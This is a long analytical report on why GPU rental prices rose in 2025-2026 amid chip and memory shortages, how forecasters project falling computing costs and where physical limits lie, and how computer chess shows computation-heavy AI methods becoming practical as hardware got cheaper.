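SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing capacity every month.

Until then the price had been falling for more than two years. The price history accompanying SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023. By March 2026, five months of increases had reversed about a year and a half of decline, returning the price to its level in the second quarter of 2024.

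Rental prices rose because more people wanted the chips. An H100 rented in March 2026 was often the same physical chip that somebody had rented for less in October. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand to AI agents, image and video generation, and the spread of openly available models, all of which need computation every time somebody uses them. Supply couldn't respond quickly, and by March customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

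Rents for older chips rose, although many observers had expected them to fall after the arrival of Blackwell chips, which do more computation per dollar. A better chip lowers the rent of an older one only if renters can get the better chip. In March, SemiAnalysis predicted that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall, reasoning that AI tools returned five to ten times their cost, so customers could tolerate much higher prices. The firm helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, so it has a stake in the market, but its prediction held up for the next seven months.

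Other price trackers recorded increases for several chip generations:

- The data firm Silicon Data had the H100 rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The B200, a Blackwell chip, went from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.
- The rental-price tracker Ornn had rents up 160% since January for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which relayed an October analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Even the A100, which dates from 2020, cost more than in January.

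In terms of computation per dollar, these are the H100 prices in order:

| How the buyer gets an H100 | Price | FLOP per $ |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in 2025 and used for three years, chip only | $26,000 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 an hour | 8.5 × 10^17 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 an hour | 6.1 × 10^17 |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 an hour | 5.3 × 10^17 |
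| Advertised rates, October 2026 | $3.53 an hour | 4.1 × 10^17 |

### Why the rental indices disagree

The trackers agree that rents were higher in October 2026 than in January, but they differ on how much and when rents rose. Silicon Data's 10–16% rise in B200 rents by August is hard to reconcile with Ornn's 120% by October, even allowing for the steep climb in the autumn. For the first quarter, they disagreed even on whether rents rose or fell. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the Ornn data, shows rents for most chips falling, while SemiAnalysis found contract prices rising sharply.

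SemiAnalysis' own figures differ by type of deal. Its composite index, which gives large cloud companies the most weight, barely changed between October 2025 ($2.84) and March 2026 ($2.80), while one-year contract prices rose 38%. Providers rarely change the list price of on-demand rentals, which customers can start and stop at will. When demand rises, the chips sell out, as they had by February, and nobody can rent at the list price. Contract prices are the better guide because most rentals by value happen under contracts, but the parties negotiate them privately, so trackers have to rely on surveys.

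Some of the confusion comes from news reports using the same figure, 143%, for different things. The Russian article gives it as the H200's rent increase since January. According to Asianet Newsable, it was the top of a range Andreessen Horowitz gave when comparing actual rents with what they would have been if the chips had lost value evenly over six years.

The head of the data-centre company Crusoe went further, saying in *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*, a Korean report from October, that H100s now rent for more than when they first became available in 2023. SemiAnalysis' data don't support this. The mid-October price of $2.74 is near the bottom of the range for one-year contracts in early 2023, and the composite index stood at $6.62 in the second half of that year. Crusoe rents out computing capacity, so it has an interest in showing that old chips hold their value.

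Nvidia rates the B200 at about two and a quarter times the H100's 16-bit speed. According to Silicon Data, renting a B200 cost about two and a half times as much as renting an H100 in January and just under twice as much in August. Renters doing 16-bit work therefore got slightly less computation per dollar from the B200 in January and perhaps 20% more in August. In Epoch AI's data, buyers got 76% more computation per dollar from the GB200, a closely related product, than from the H100, so chip owners were keeping most of the benefit of the new generation.

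### The memory shortage

AI chips need a lot of fast memory close to the processor, and their servers also need ordinary memory. Both kinds became scarce. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for DDR5, the standard memory in new servers, would reach about five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers then raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. In response, some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects, which left even fewer chips to rent.

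Memory seems to have become more important to rental prices. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. In late November, it rented for $6.53 an hour according to Ornn, more than twice the October price of an H100 on the index of completed rentals. The ratio is rough because the two prices come from different weeks and possibly different kinds of deal. But the two chips have the same peak speed, so much of the premium is probably for memory, which FLOP per dollar doesn't measure.

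New hardware also got more expensive. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that Nvidia launched the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU for workstations, at about $8,565 in March 2025, then listed it at $13,250 in early 2026 and later at $16,000. The chip hadn't changed, so its FLOP/s per dollar fell by 46%. Epoch AI's series would miss an increase like this because it ends in 2025 and gives most chips a fixed price.

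In *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce forecast that the largest cloud companies would increase capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It expected memory to make up 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $93 on memory, and $297 in 2027, including $202 on memory. Memory would account for all of the increase in 2027, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall from $105 to $95.

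The pressure has since eased a little. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects contract prices for conventional DRAM, a computer's main working memory, to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter. Long-term agreements help limit the rise by capping the price of nearly half of all purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. For 2027, EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecast increases of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Together, these would leave prices 8–31% higher than at the end of 2026.

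By late November TrendForce expected DRAM prices to start falling in 2028, or in the last quarter of 2027 if demand weakens early, according to 聯合新聞網's *DRAM漲價潮恐反轉！*. Memory makers are building new capacity, and TrendForce expects total supply to grow clearly every year through 2028. A month earlier, the trade-press article *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. Both forecasts could be right if the makers are producing more but reserving it for their largest customers.

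### The price cuts of November

The first clear signs of cheaper rents came in November. SpaceX, which rents AI computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, close to what large customers already paid. Sen also writes in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX offered them to new tenants at around $5 an hour for early 2027.

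Ornn's figures fell too. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by the end of November the B300, a more powerful Blackwell chip, was 24% below its mid-October level, and the H200 was down 16% and the B200 about 9% since early November. On December 4, SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many contracts.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that multi-year rents for some advanced chips had dropped 30–40% within weeks, and several outlets repeated the claim. This is the steepest reported drop, but it deserves the least weight because, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, it came from one executive at a company that runs AI models for customers. A named source, the head of the AI company Featherless, had signed three- to five-year contracts at up to 20% below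 October's average. NOWnews also mentions a small rebound in the last days of November.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and rising significantly for large groups with fast networks. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* notes that he gave no percentages. Musk had chips to rent out and was also looking for chips to rent, so it is hard to say which way his interests would bias him. If he is right, a sponsor planning one enormous training run faced rising rents, because such a run needs a large group of chips with a fast network.

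财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026) gives two reasons for the reported fall of up to 40% in Nvidia chip rental prices. AI companies wanted fewer chips because borrowing had become more expensive and data centres were taking too long to build. A US export rule had also left a temporary surplus of chips on the American market.

### A broken trend, or scarcity on top of one?

The export rule is close to an experiment. On November 16 the US government stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Operators in Southeast Asia then had chips they could no longer rent to their Chinese customers, and Chinese companies had to look for chips at home, where Nvidia's best are available only through smugglers.

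Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, reports that rents for the B300 rose nearly 10% in China in the weeks after mid-November, while in the United States they fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. A server with eight of the chips cost about $3 million in China and between $770,000 and $1.2 million in the United States. These are black-market quotes from a handful of resellers, so the exact amounts are uncertain. But no change in manufacturing could have made the same chip more expensive to rent in one country and cheaper in another within weeks.

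During the last shortage, in 2023 and 2024, AI companies rushed to buy H100s, and server makers used the tight supply to widen their margins. SemiAnalysis' composite index of H100 rents fell 57%, from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.84 in October 2025. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's purchase price for the chip fell only 13%. Most of the drop in rent therefore came from the end of the shortage, so anyone who measured progress by rents between 2023 and 2025 would have overestimated it.

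However, renting computation has become only slightly cheaper since 2023. One-year H100 contracts cost about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 and about $2.40 in April 2026, a fall of roughly a fifth in three years. Chips were scarce in both periods, so comparing them should cancel out the effect of scarcity and show the underlying trend. If rental prices had kept pace with progress in chips, the same amount of computation would have become 57% cheaper at Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's rate, or 70% cheaper at Epoch AI's newer one.

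But this comparison only works if the two shortages were equally severe, and they probably weren't. In October 2025 providers were renting out H100s at $1.70 an hour and competing for customers. By March 2026 the price had risen 40%, but the chips already in their data centres had not become 40% more expensive to run, so most of the increase was extra profit. Chip buyers got about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. Production costs most likely kept falling, and sellers kept the difference as profit.

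This could still prove wrong for two reasons. First, nobody has yet published a sales-weighted figure for 2026, and if Nvidia's data-centre chips rose in price as much as the RTX PRO 6000 did, buyers will be getting less performance for their money. Second, memory prices should fall when new factories open, but memory bandwidth was improving slowly long before the shortage, so a return to normal prices would not make memory-heavy methods cheap.

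High prices also encourage suppliers to produce more chips. In June the bank JPMorgan estimated that shipments of new AI chips would grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. If demand grows even faster, chips could stay scarce for years. A sponsor has to pay the market price however little the chips cost to make, though a company that designs its own chips, as Google does, is better protected.

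Under the waiting-time formula, a price increase delays the date a method becomes affordable by the tenfold time multiplied by the logarithm of the increase. At tenfold times of 5.8 to 8.2 years, the 38% rise in H100 contract prices adds a delay of about one year, and the 160% rise in H200 rents adds 2.5 to 3.5 years. These delays matter for a method that was about to become affordable in 2026, but they affect one that is still a million times too expensive only if the shortage lasts for decades.

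## How are these trends projected forward, and what could end them?

After a shortage like that of 2026, a method becomes affordable a few years later than forecast, but if the forecast assumes the wrong long-run rate of cost decline, the delay can be decades. Forecasters have three standard ways to project falling costs. Two treat progress as a function of time, and the third treats it as a function of the amount produced.

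### Three ways to extend a trend

The simplest method is to plot the logarithm of cost against time, which turns a steady percentage decline into a straight line, and to continue the line that best fits the past:

**y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)**

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average change per year (negative if the technology is getting cheaper), and e(t) is a random error. Errors do not carry over from one year to the next, so if a shortage makes chips unusually expensive one year, the forecast for the next year is still on the trend line.

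Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead:

**y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)**

In a random walk, each year's cost is the previous year's cost changed by the average amount μ and a random shock, n(t), that never wears off. The forecast therefore starts from today's price. At the end of 2026, a forecaster who fits a straight line to H100 rents treats this year's increase as an error that will disappear, while one who uses a random walk carries all of it into every later year. The evidence that scarcity caused the increase favours the straight line here, but forecasters rarely know the cause of a jump so soon.

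The third method goes back to Theodore Wright, who observed in a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing that the cost of a unit falls by a constant fraction every time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles:

**cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)**

B and w are constants. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing, though larger factories and research also contribute.

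Researchers who compare these methods use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast if production grows exponentially, because when cumulative production grows at a continuous rate g, costs fall at the steady rate w × g under Wright's law. The forecasts differ when production growth speeds up or slows down. Under Wright's law, an AI boom that made chip production grow faster would also make costs fall faster, and a collapse in AI spending would slow the decline, while under Moore's law costs would keep falling at the same rate in either case.

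### What happened when researchers tested the methods

Hindcasting means making a forecast from the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas this way on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Their results were so similar because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula from Nordhaus that combined time and production fitted the past well but made large, erratic errors when forecasting, so the paper left it out of the comparison.

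Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products and technologies. They found that Moore's law predicts costs in a given year as well as Wright's law does if business continues as usual. Their test also favored Wright's law, because it assumed that the forecaster already knew future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. A good fit doesn't prove that production causes the savings, since lower prices lead people to buy more.

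A time-based projection is a reasonable default for estimating when an AI method will become practical. Wright's law is more useful for estimating how a large change in chip production might affect the cost of computing.

Farmer and Lafond put more effort into measuring how wrong such projections are. They estimated each trend from only five yearly changes in cost, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies. Once they adjusted the random-walk model for autocorrelation, the tendency of a good year to follow a good year, it roughly predicted how the errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead. Without that adjustment, the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Using more years of history improved the forecasts.

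The real record of trend forecasts is probably somewhat worse than this. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear power, because the full data did not show a clear fall in their costs. Forecasters at the time could not have known which ones to remove. Progress also tended to be slower than predicted in forecasts of more than about 11 years, although few of the technologies had enough data to test this.

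### A ten-year projection

Under a random walk, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is:

**K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the second comes from the error in estimating μ. The second term is larger when the forecast extends more than m years ahead. If shocks are as autocorrelated as Farmer and Lafond estimated, the error band is about a third wider at ten years.

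For GPUs, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's doubling time of 2.46 years is equivalent to a μ of 0.28 per year, and their data cover 15 years. They did not publish a K, but Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Their fitted relationship gives a K of about 0.23 for a technology improving at this rate, and the value they measured for transistors was 0.24. With K at 0.24, computation per dollar grows as follows:

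| Years ahead | Central forecast | Two-thirds range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 1.0–1.7× | 0.8–2.2× |
| 5 | 4.1× | 1.8–9.2× | 0.8–21× |
| 10 | 17× | 4.5–62× | 1.2–230× |
| 20 | 280× | 31–2,600× | 3.3–23,000× |

A straight-line forecast can look more certain than it is. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 95% interval for the doubling time implies that GPU performance per dollar will grow between 13-fold and 22-fold over ten years. That range covers only the uncertainty in measuring the past trend, and it is valid only if the trend continues unchanged.

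Nordhaus's data suggest that the wider band is not excessive. Extending each decade's growth rate into the next would have produced errors by factors of 1.3, 1.8, 4.5, 190 and 3.7. At ten years, the two-thirds range allows for an error by a factor of 3.7 in either direction, and the 95% range allows for a factor of 14. The error of 190, from a forecast made in 1985, falls far outside both ranges.

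A method that is 17 times too expensive becomes affordable in 10 years under the central forecast, in about 6.5 years at the fast end of the two-thirds range, and in 17 years at the slow end. For a method that is a thousand times too expensive, like the 10^30 FLOP example, the central wait is 25 years and the range is 17.5 to 38 years, or from about 2044 to 2065. The range extends further on the late side because slow progress also leaves more time for shocks to accumulate. These longer waits go beyond the 20 years that Farmer and Lafond tested, and they assume that no physical limit interrupts the trend.

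### What forecasters predicted in 2022

People can use information that a formula leaves out, so their forecasts might be better. Between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 89 experts on catastrophic risks and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. One question was what the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor would be at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

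In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) converted the superforecasters' answers into operations per dollar. Their median for 2024 was 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, with a 90% range of about 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18. They expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take nearly 14 years.

In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the best GPUs delivered 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, already six times the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 and well outside their range. On the superforecasters' trend, computing would not have become that cheap until about 2034.

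Most of the error came from outdated starting prices. The question linked to an old Wikipedia article, and many participants relied on it without checking newer prices, so they predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying. One team acknowledged in its summary that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Some of the sixfold gap may also come from converting a price per unit of speed into total operations, which requires assumptions about precision and working life.

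Even careful people could have struggled to find the right starting price for a projection. In a later update, AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) put the price of a billion FLOP/s in November 2017 at between $0.03 and $3. That hundredfold range makes the projected date when a method becomes affordable uncertain by twice the time prices take to fall tenfold, even if the rate of decline is known.

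The later forecasts will probably turn out too pessimistic as well. If the cost of computing falls steadily between the 2024 and 2050 medians, a dollar would buy about 2 × 10^18 FLOP in 2030, less than half the 2023 estimate, and roughly 6 × 10^19 in 2050. Starting from the 2023 estimate, GPUs improving at Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's rate would reach the 2050 figure in the early 2030s. For the 2050 forecast to be right, price-performance would have to double only once every seven years from 2023 on.

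Some of the superforecasters' reasons for expecting slow progress, such as physical limits and a war over Taiwan, could still prove correct. But the tournament offers little reason to prefer forecasters' judgement to extending the current trend. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers, on subjects including AI, climate technology and weapons. Neither individual participants nor the median of all the forecasts beat a simple algorithm that extended the trend.

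### How small can a transistor get?

A formula fitted to past costs contains no information about limits that the technology has not yet reached. To account for such limits, forecasters need a model of the chip itself. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to predict a GPU's speed from the size of its transistors and its number of cores. In its projection, both features follow their past trends until they reach a limit.

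Epoch AI expects transistors to stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. At that scale, electrons leak through barriers only a few atoms thick, and tiny manufacturing variations can ruin a device. After that, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores become too simple to work well. The median dates in Epoch's model are 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. By then, the fastest GPUs would perform between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores.

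Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, launched in 2025, is already above the bottom of that range, with a rated 32-bit speed of about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That leaves room for at most an eightfold increase, slightly less than one order of magnitude. Epoch AI cites another estimate that 20 to 100 times as many transistors could fit in a given area, an increase of 1.3 to 2 orders of magnitude. The upper end depends on whether manufacturers can stack circuits in layers.

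Epoch AI also gives a much larger limit of 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. This calculation appears to leave out the chip's price by mistake, since a chip running at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for three years performs 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP in total. If the chip cost $10,000, a dollar would buy only 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. The published figure implies that computing could get at least 10,000 times cheaper than it is today, but the model supports perhaps a tenfold improvement.

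The modellers explain in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Predicting GPU performance*, that they had wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found prices too hard to predict. Speed alone may matter more than speed per dollar to some buyers. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* notes that if the big AI developers are short of time rather than money, the computation they use should grow with the peak speed of chips.

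Nobody can make a conventional transistor smaller than an atom, but the effect of this limit on performance is much less certain. Epoch AI leaves out stacked designs and assumes that cores will never need fewer transistors than past ones did. It also uses the manufacturer's name for each generation, such as "5 nanometres", as a proxy for transistor size. The names tracked transistor size in the past, but they no longer describe any dimension on the chip.

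### Energy and the Landauer bound

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 drawing 700 watts at its peak 16-bit speed uses 7 × 10^−13 joules per FLOP, about 240 million times as much.

Conventional circuits erase many bits in a single operation, so most of that gap is not room for improvement. If a 16-bit operation erases between 1,000 and 10,000 bits, the gap shrinks to a factor of between 24,000 and 240,000, or 4.4 to 5.4 orders of magnitude. Ordinary transistors can't close the remaining gap, because they need extra energy to switch reliably and more is lost in the wires between them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that chips made with today's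 standard transistor technology could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. That estimate depends on several uncertain engineering assumptions, while Landauer's bound is well-established physics.

According to Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, which summarises an Epoch AI study of 47 AI chips, energy efficiency doubled every three years between 2010 and 2023. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take until the mid-2040s.

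Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing today, but it limits how cheap computing can get. Even if an H100 were free, its electricity would cost 7 cents an hour, so a dollar would buy only 2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 20 times the roughly 10^18 it buys today. If chips were 200 times as energy-efficient, that limit would rise to 4 × 10^21 FLOP per dollar.

On these assumptions, the price of computing on conventional chips can fall by about 3.6 more orders of magnitude before the cost of electricity alone prevents further declines. That is enough for the billion-dollar run of 10^30 FLOP, which needs three orders of magnitude, but not for a method that is a million times too expensive, which needs six. Electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour instead of 10 would add one more order of magnitude.

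### Moving data

Large training runs have a different limit, which more money does not remove. Each training step must pass through the network's layers in order, and thousands of chips must exchange results before the next step can start. Developers can give the chips more work per step by processing data in larger batches, but past a certain batch size, the extra data in each step improves the model less and less.

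Longterm Wiki's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training*, a summary of another Epoch AI report, says that data movement starts to make training less efficient above about 10^28 FLOP. It puts a harder limit, the "latency wall" caused by the minimum time each step takes, at 2 × 10^31 FLOP. These thresholds are two and about five orders of magnitude above a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would cost $100 million at today's rounded price. Epoch AI has also published an estimate in which the wall could begin at around 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

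Those two estimates differ by a factor of nearly seven, and both depend on current chips, networks and training methods. They also describe a limit on the size of a single run in a fixed time, not on the price of an operation. A brute-force search that splits into millions of independent pieces could avoid this limit almost entirely.

Better data movement could make existing chips more productive, but only up to their rated speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* puts typical utilisation at 20–70% of that speed for training neural networks and 5–20% for common supercomputing jobs. This leaves room for a one-time speedup of at most 1.4 to 5 times for neural-network training, and perhaps 5 to 20 times for other computation-heavy methods. Memory and communication matter so much for running trained models that Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 that compares chips on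 both as well as on FLOP/s.

### Factories and researchers

Smaller transistors need more expensive factories. A leading-edge plant costs roughly $20 billion, and under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, that cost doubles every four years. A plant would then cost $200 billion in about 13 years, which five years of Anthropic's current spending on computing would cover. Over the same period, computation per dollar would grow about 40-fold at Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's rate. A further tenfold rise, to $2 trillion per plant, is much harder to imagine. This is the least definite of the limits, since it depends on how much customers will pay for chips and on Rock's law, which may not hold.

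Each improvement also takes more research than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth in transistors per chip, a steady 35% a year compounded continuously, with the research effort behind it. Maintaining that growth came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by about 7% a year, so the industry had to double its research effort roughly every decade to keep the rate constant.

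This trend does not imply a maximum number of transistors, so it does not show how many orders of magnitude of growth are left. If research budgets stopped growing, the number of researchers stayed fixed, and progress got harder in the same proportion as chips improved, transistor counts would grow about 14-fold in the first decade, compared with 33-fold on the old trend. After thirty years, they would have grown about 300-fold instead of 36,000-fold.

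The decline in research productivity is well established for transistor density. Applying it to price-performance is more speculative, because software, chip architecture and competition also affect what a buyer gets. The decline matters for AI forecasts because chip companies pay for research out of sales, and sales of AI chips have been growing very quickly. If AI spending levels off, hardware progress is likely to slow too, so the two growth rates in the waiting-time formula are not independent.

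### Have people predicted the end too often?

Engineers have predicted the end of Moore's law for decades, and the obvious reply to any new limit is that earlier ones did not hold. In 1972, Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that transistors could become about ten times smaller than the smallest in use. Transistors have since shrunk by a factor of several hundred, because engineers found new materials and shapes that avoided the problems Hoeneisen and Mead had identified.

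The reply is right about transistor counts but weaker for price. Dennard scaling broke down in the 2000s, and progress in CPU price-performance slowed sharply. GPUs and low-precision arithmetic kept AI computing on a faster trend than CPUs, but jobs that needed a CPU or 64-bit numbers benefited much less. An AI forecaster who dismissed every warning would have correctly predicted that chips would keep improving, but would have overestimated how fast many kinds of computation would get cheaper.

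Transistors also have less room to shrink than they did in 1972. The smallest transistors then were thousands of atoms long, and some layers in today's are only a few atoms thick. Engineers' past success in getting around limits is good evidence that they will find some further improvements, but not that shrinking alone will provide another factor of several hundred.

The most specific predictions can soon be tested. The semiconductor industry's 2022 roadmap, as cited by Epoch AI, projected that transistors would shrink more slowly and that their size would level off around 2028. Epoch AI's own model projects that GPU speed will reach its maximum between 2027 and 2035. The newest manufacturing process is consistent with the slowdown so far. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, started mass production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025. By the company's figures,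 it fits only about 15% more transistors into the same area than the previous generation. At that pace, density would take five generations to double. Power use at the same speed fell by 25–30%, which is a more useful gain for data centres.

### Ways past a limit

Specialised chips have produced the largest recent gains. Much of the improvement came from using fewer bits to represent each number, which can yield little further gain. Chips designed for one company's own models, such as Google's TPUs, may still beat general-purpose ones. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, so without technical progress, competition could make its chips at most about four times cheaper. Buyers would save less than that overall, because they also pay for servers, buildings and power. Such savings would make a method practical sooner, but they would happen only once and wouldn't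 change how fast computing costs fall in the long run.

New materials could in principle change the rate, but they are far from replacing silicon. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a working 32-bit processor made from molybdenum disulphide, a semiconductor that forms sheets three atoms thick. It had 5,900 transistors, while Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion. Optical computing, which several tournament forecasters mentioned, would move or process data with light. Reversible computing could avoid Landauer's bound by not erasing bits. Neither has a price history to extrapolate from.

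AI-assisted chip design is already in use. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests its own programs, had removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling method that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. These gains are small compared with the 32% a year that GPUs achieved on average, but AI systems have become much more capable since then.

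AI's larger effect may come through research effort. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, AI that raised chip research effort tenfold would supply about 34 years of the growth in effort needed to keep transistor counts on trend. It could speed up work in the areas with the most room for improvement, such as energy use, stacked circuits and the movement of data. But it could not make transistors smaller than atoms, and new manufacturing processes would still need years of factory trials.

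## Did past AI methods become practical when computing became cheap?

Computer chess has the longest record for testing whether computation-heavy methods become practical once people can afford to run them. Programs have played rated opponents since the 1950s, and their makers often noted how many positions the programs searched.

### How chess programs turn speed into strength

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies until it reaches a set depth or runs out of time. It scores each final position with an evaluation function, a formula that counts the pieces and weighs features such as king safety. It then works backwards from these scores to find its best move, assuming that each player picks the move best for them. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) traces this design to Claude Shannon in 1949.

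The formula can badly misjudge a position, for instance when one side is about to lose a queen. A deeper search corrects many of these mistakes because it reaches the positions where the queen is already gone. But each extra ply, meaning one move by one player, takes about six times as much work. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured the benefit of searching deeper by having versions of the program Belle play each other at different depths. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that each extra ply added about 200 points to the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, until the rating reached 2,000, and less after that. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about three-quarters of the available points in their games.

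A gain of 200 points in playing strength for each sixfold increase in computation is equivalent to roughly 260 points for each tenfold increase. As long as that rate holds, a steady percentage fall in the cost of computing raises playing strength by a steady number of points a year.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that the best chess programs went from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. Cheaper hardware could have paid for all of the growth in search, since Nordhaus's figures for each decade imply that computation per dollar rose roughly 90-million-fold over the same period.

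Moravec also credits "a handful of good ideas". One of them, alpha-beta pruning, contributed more than all the hardware. It lets a program stop analyzing a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. Hsu calculates that for a program that searches 40 billion positions per move, pruning reduces the work by a factor of up to 40 billion, depending on how well the program chooses which moves to try first. Without pruning, the computers of 1997 would have been far too slow to play world-class chess by search.

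### What Deep Blue's chips added

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. The machine, which its builders describe in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips that could only play chess. In its longer searches during the match, it averaged 126 million positions a second, enough to look about 12 plies ahead along every line in three minutes. It searched lines of forced moves as deep as 40 plies.

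Each Deep Blue chess chip had a quarter as many transistors as a Pentium II, the leading PC processor of the time, according to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2*. Yet Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need to run 100 billion instructions a second to match one chip. Moravec, using more cautious assumptions, rated all of Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) for chess and about 1,000 MIPS for anything else.

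On those figures, the special chips made the machine 3,000 times faster at chess. Computation per dollar was then growing tenfold every 3.8 years, so a team with the same budget and ordinary processors would have had to wait about 13 years for the same speed. A forecast in FLOP would have missed this speedup completely. IBM's paper *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 11.38 billion FLOP/s, but the chess chips did most of the computation, and they did not use floating-point arithmetic.

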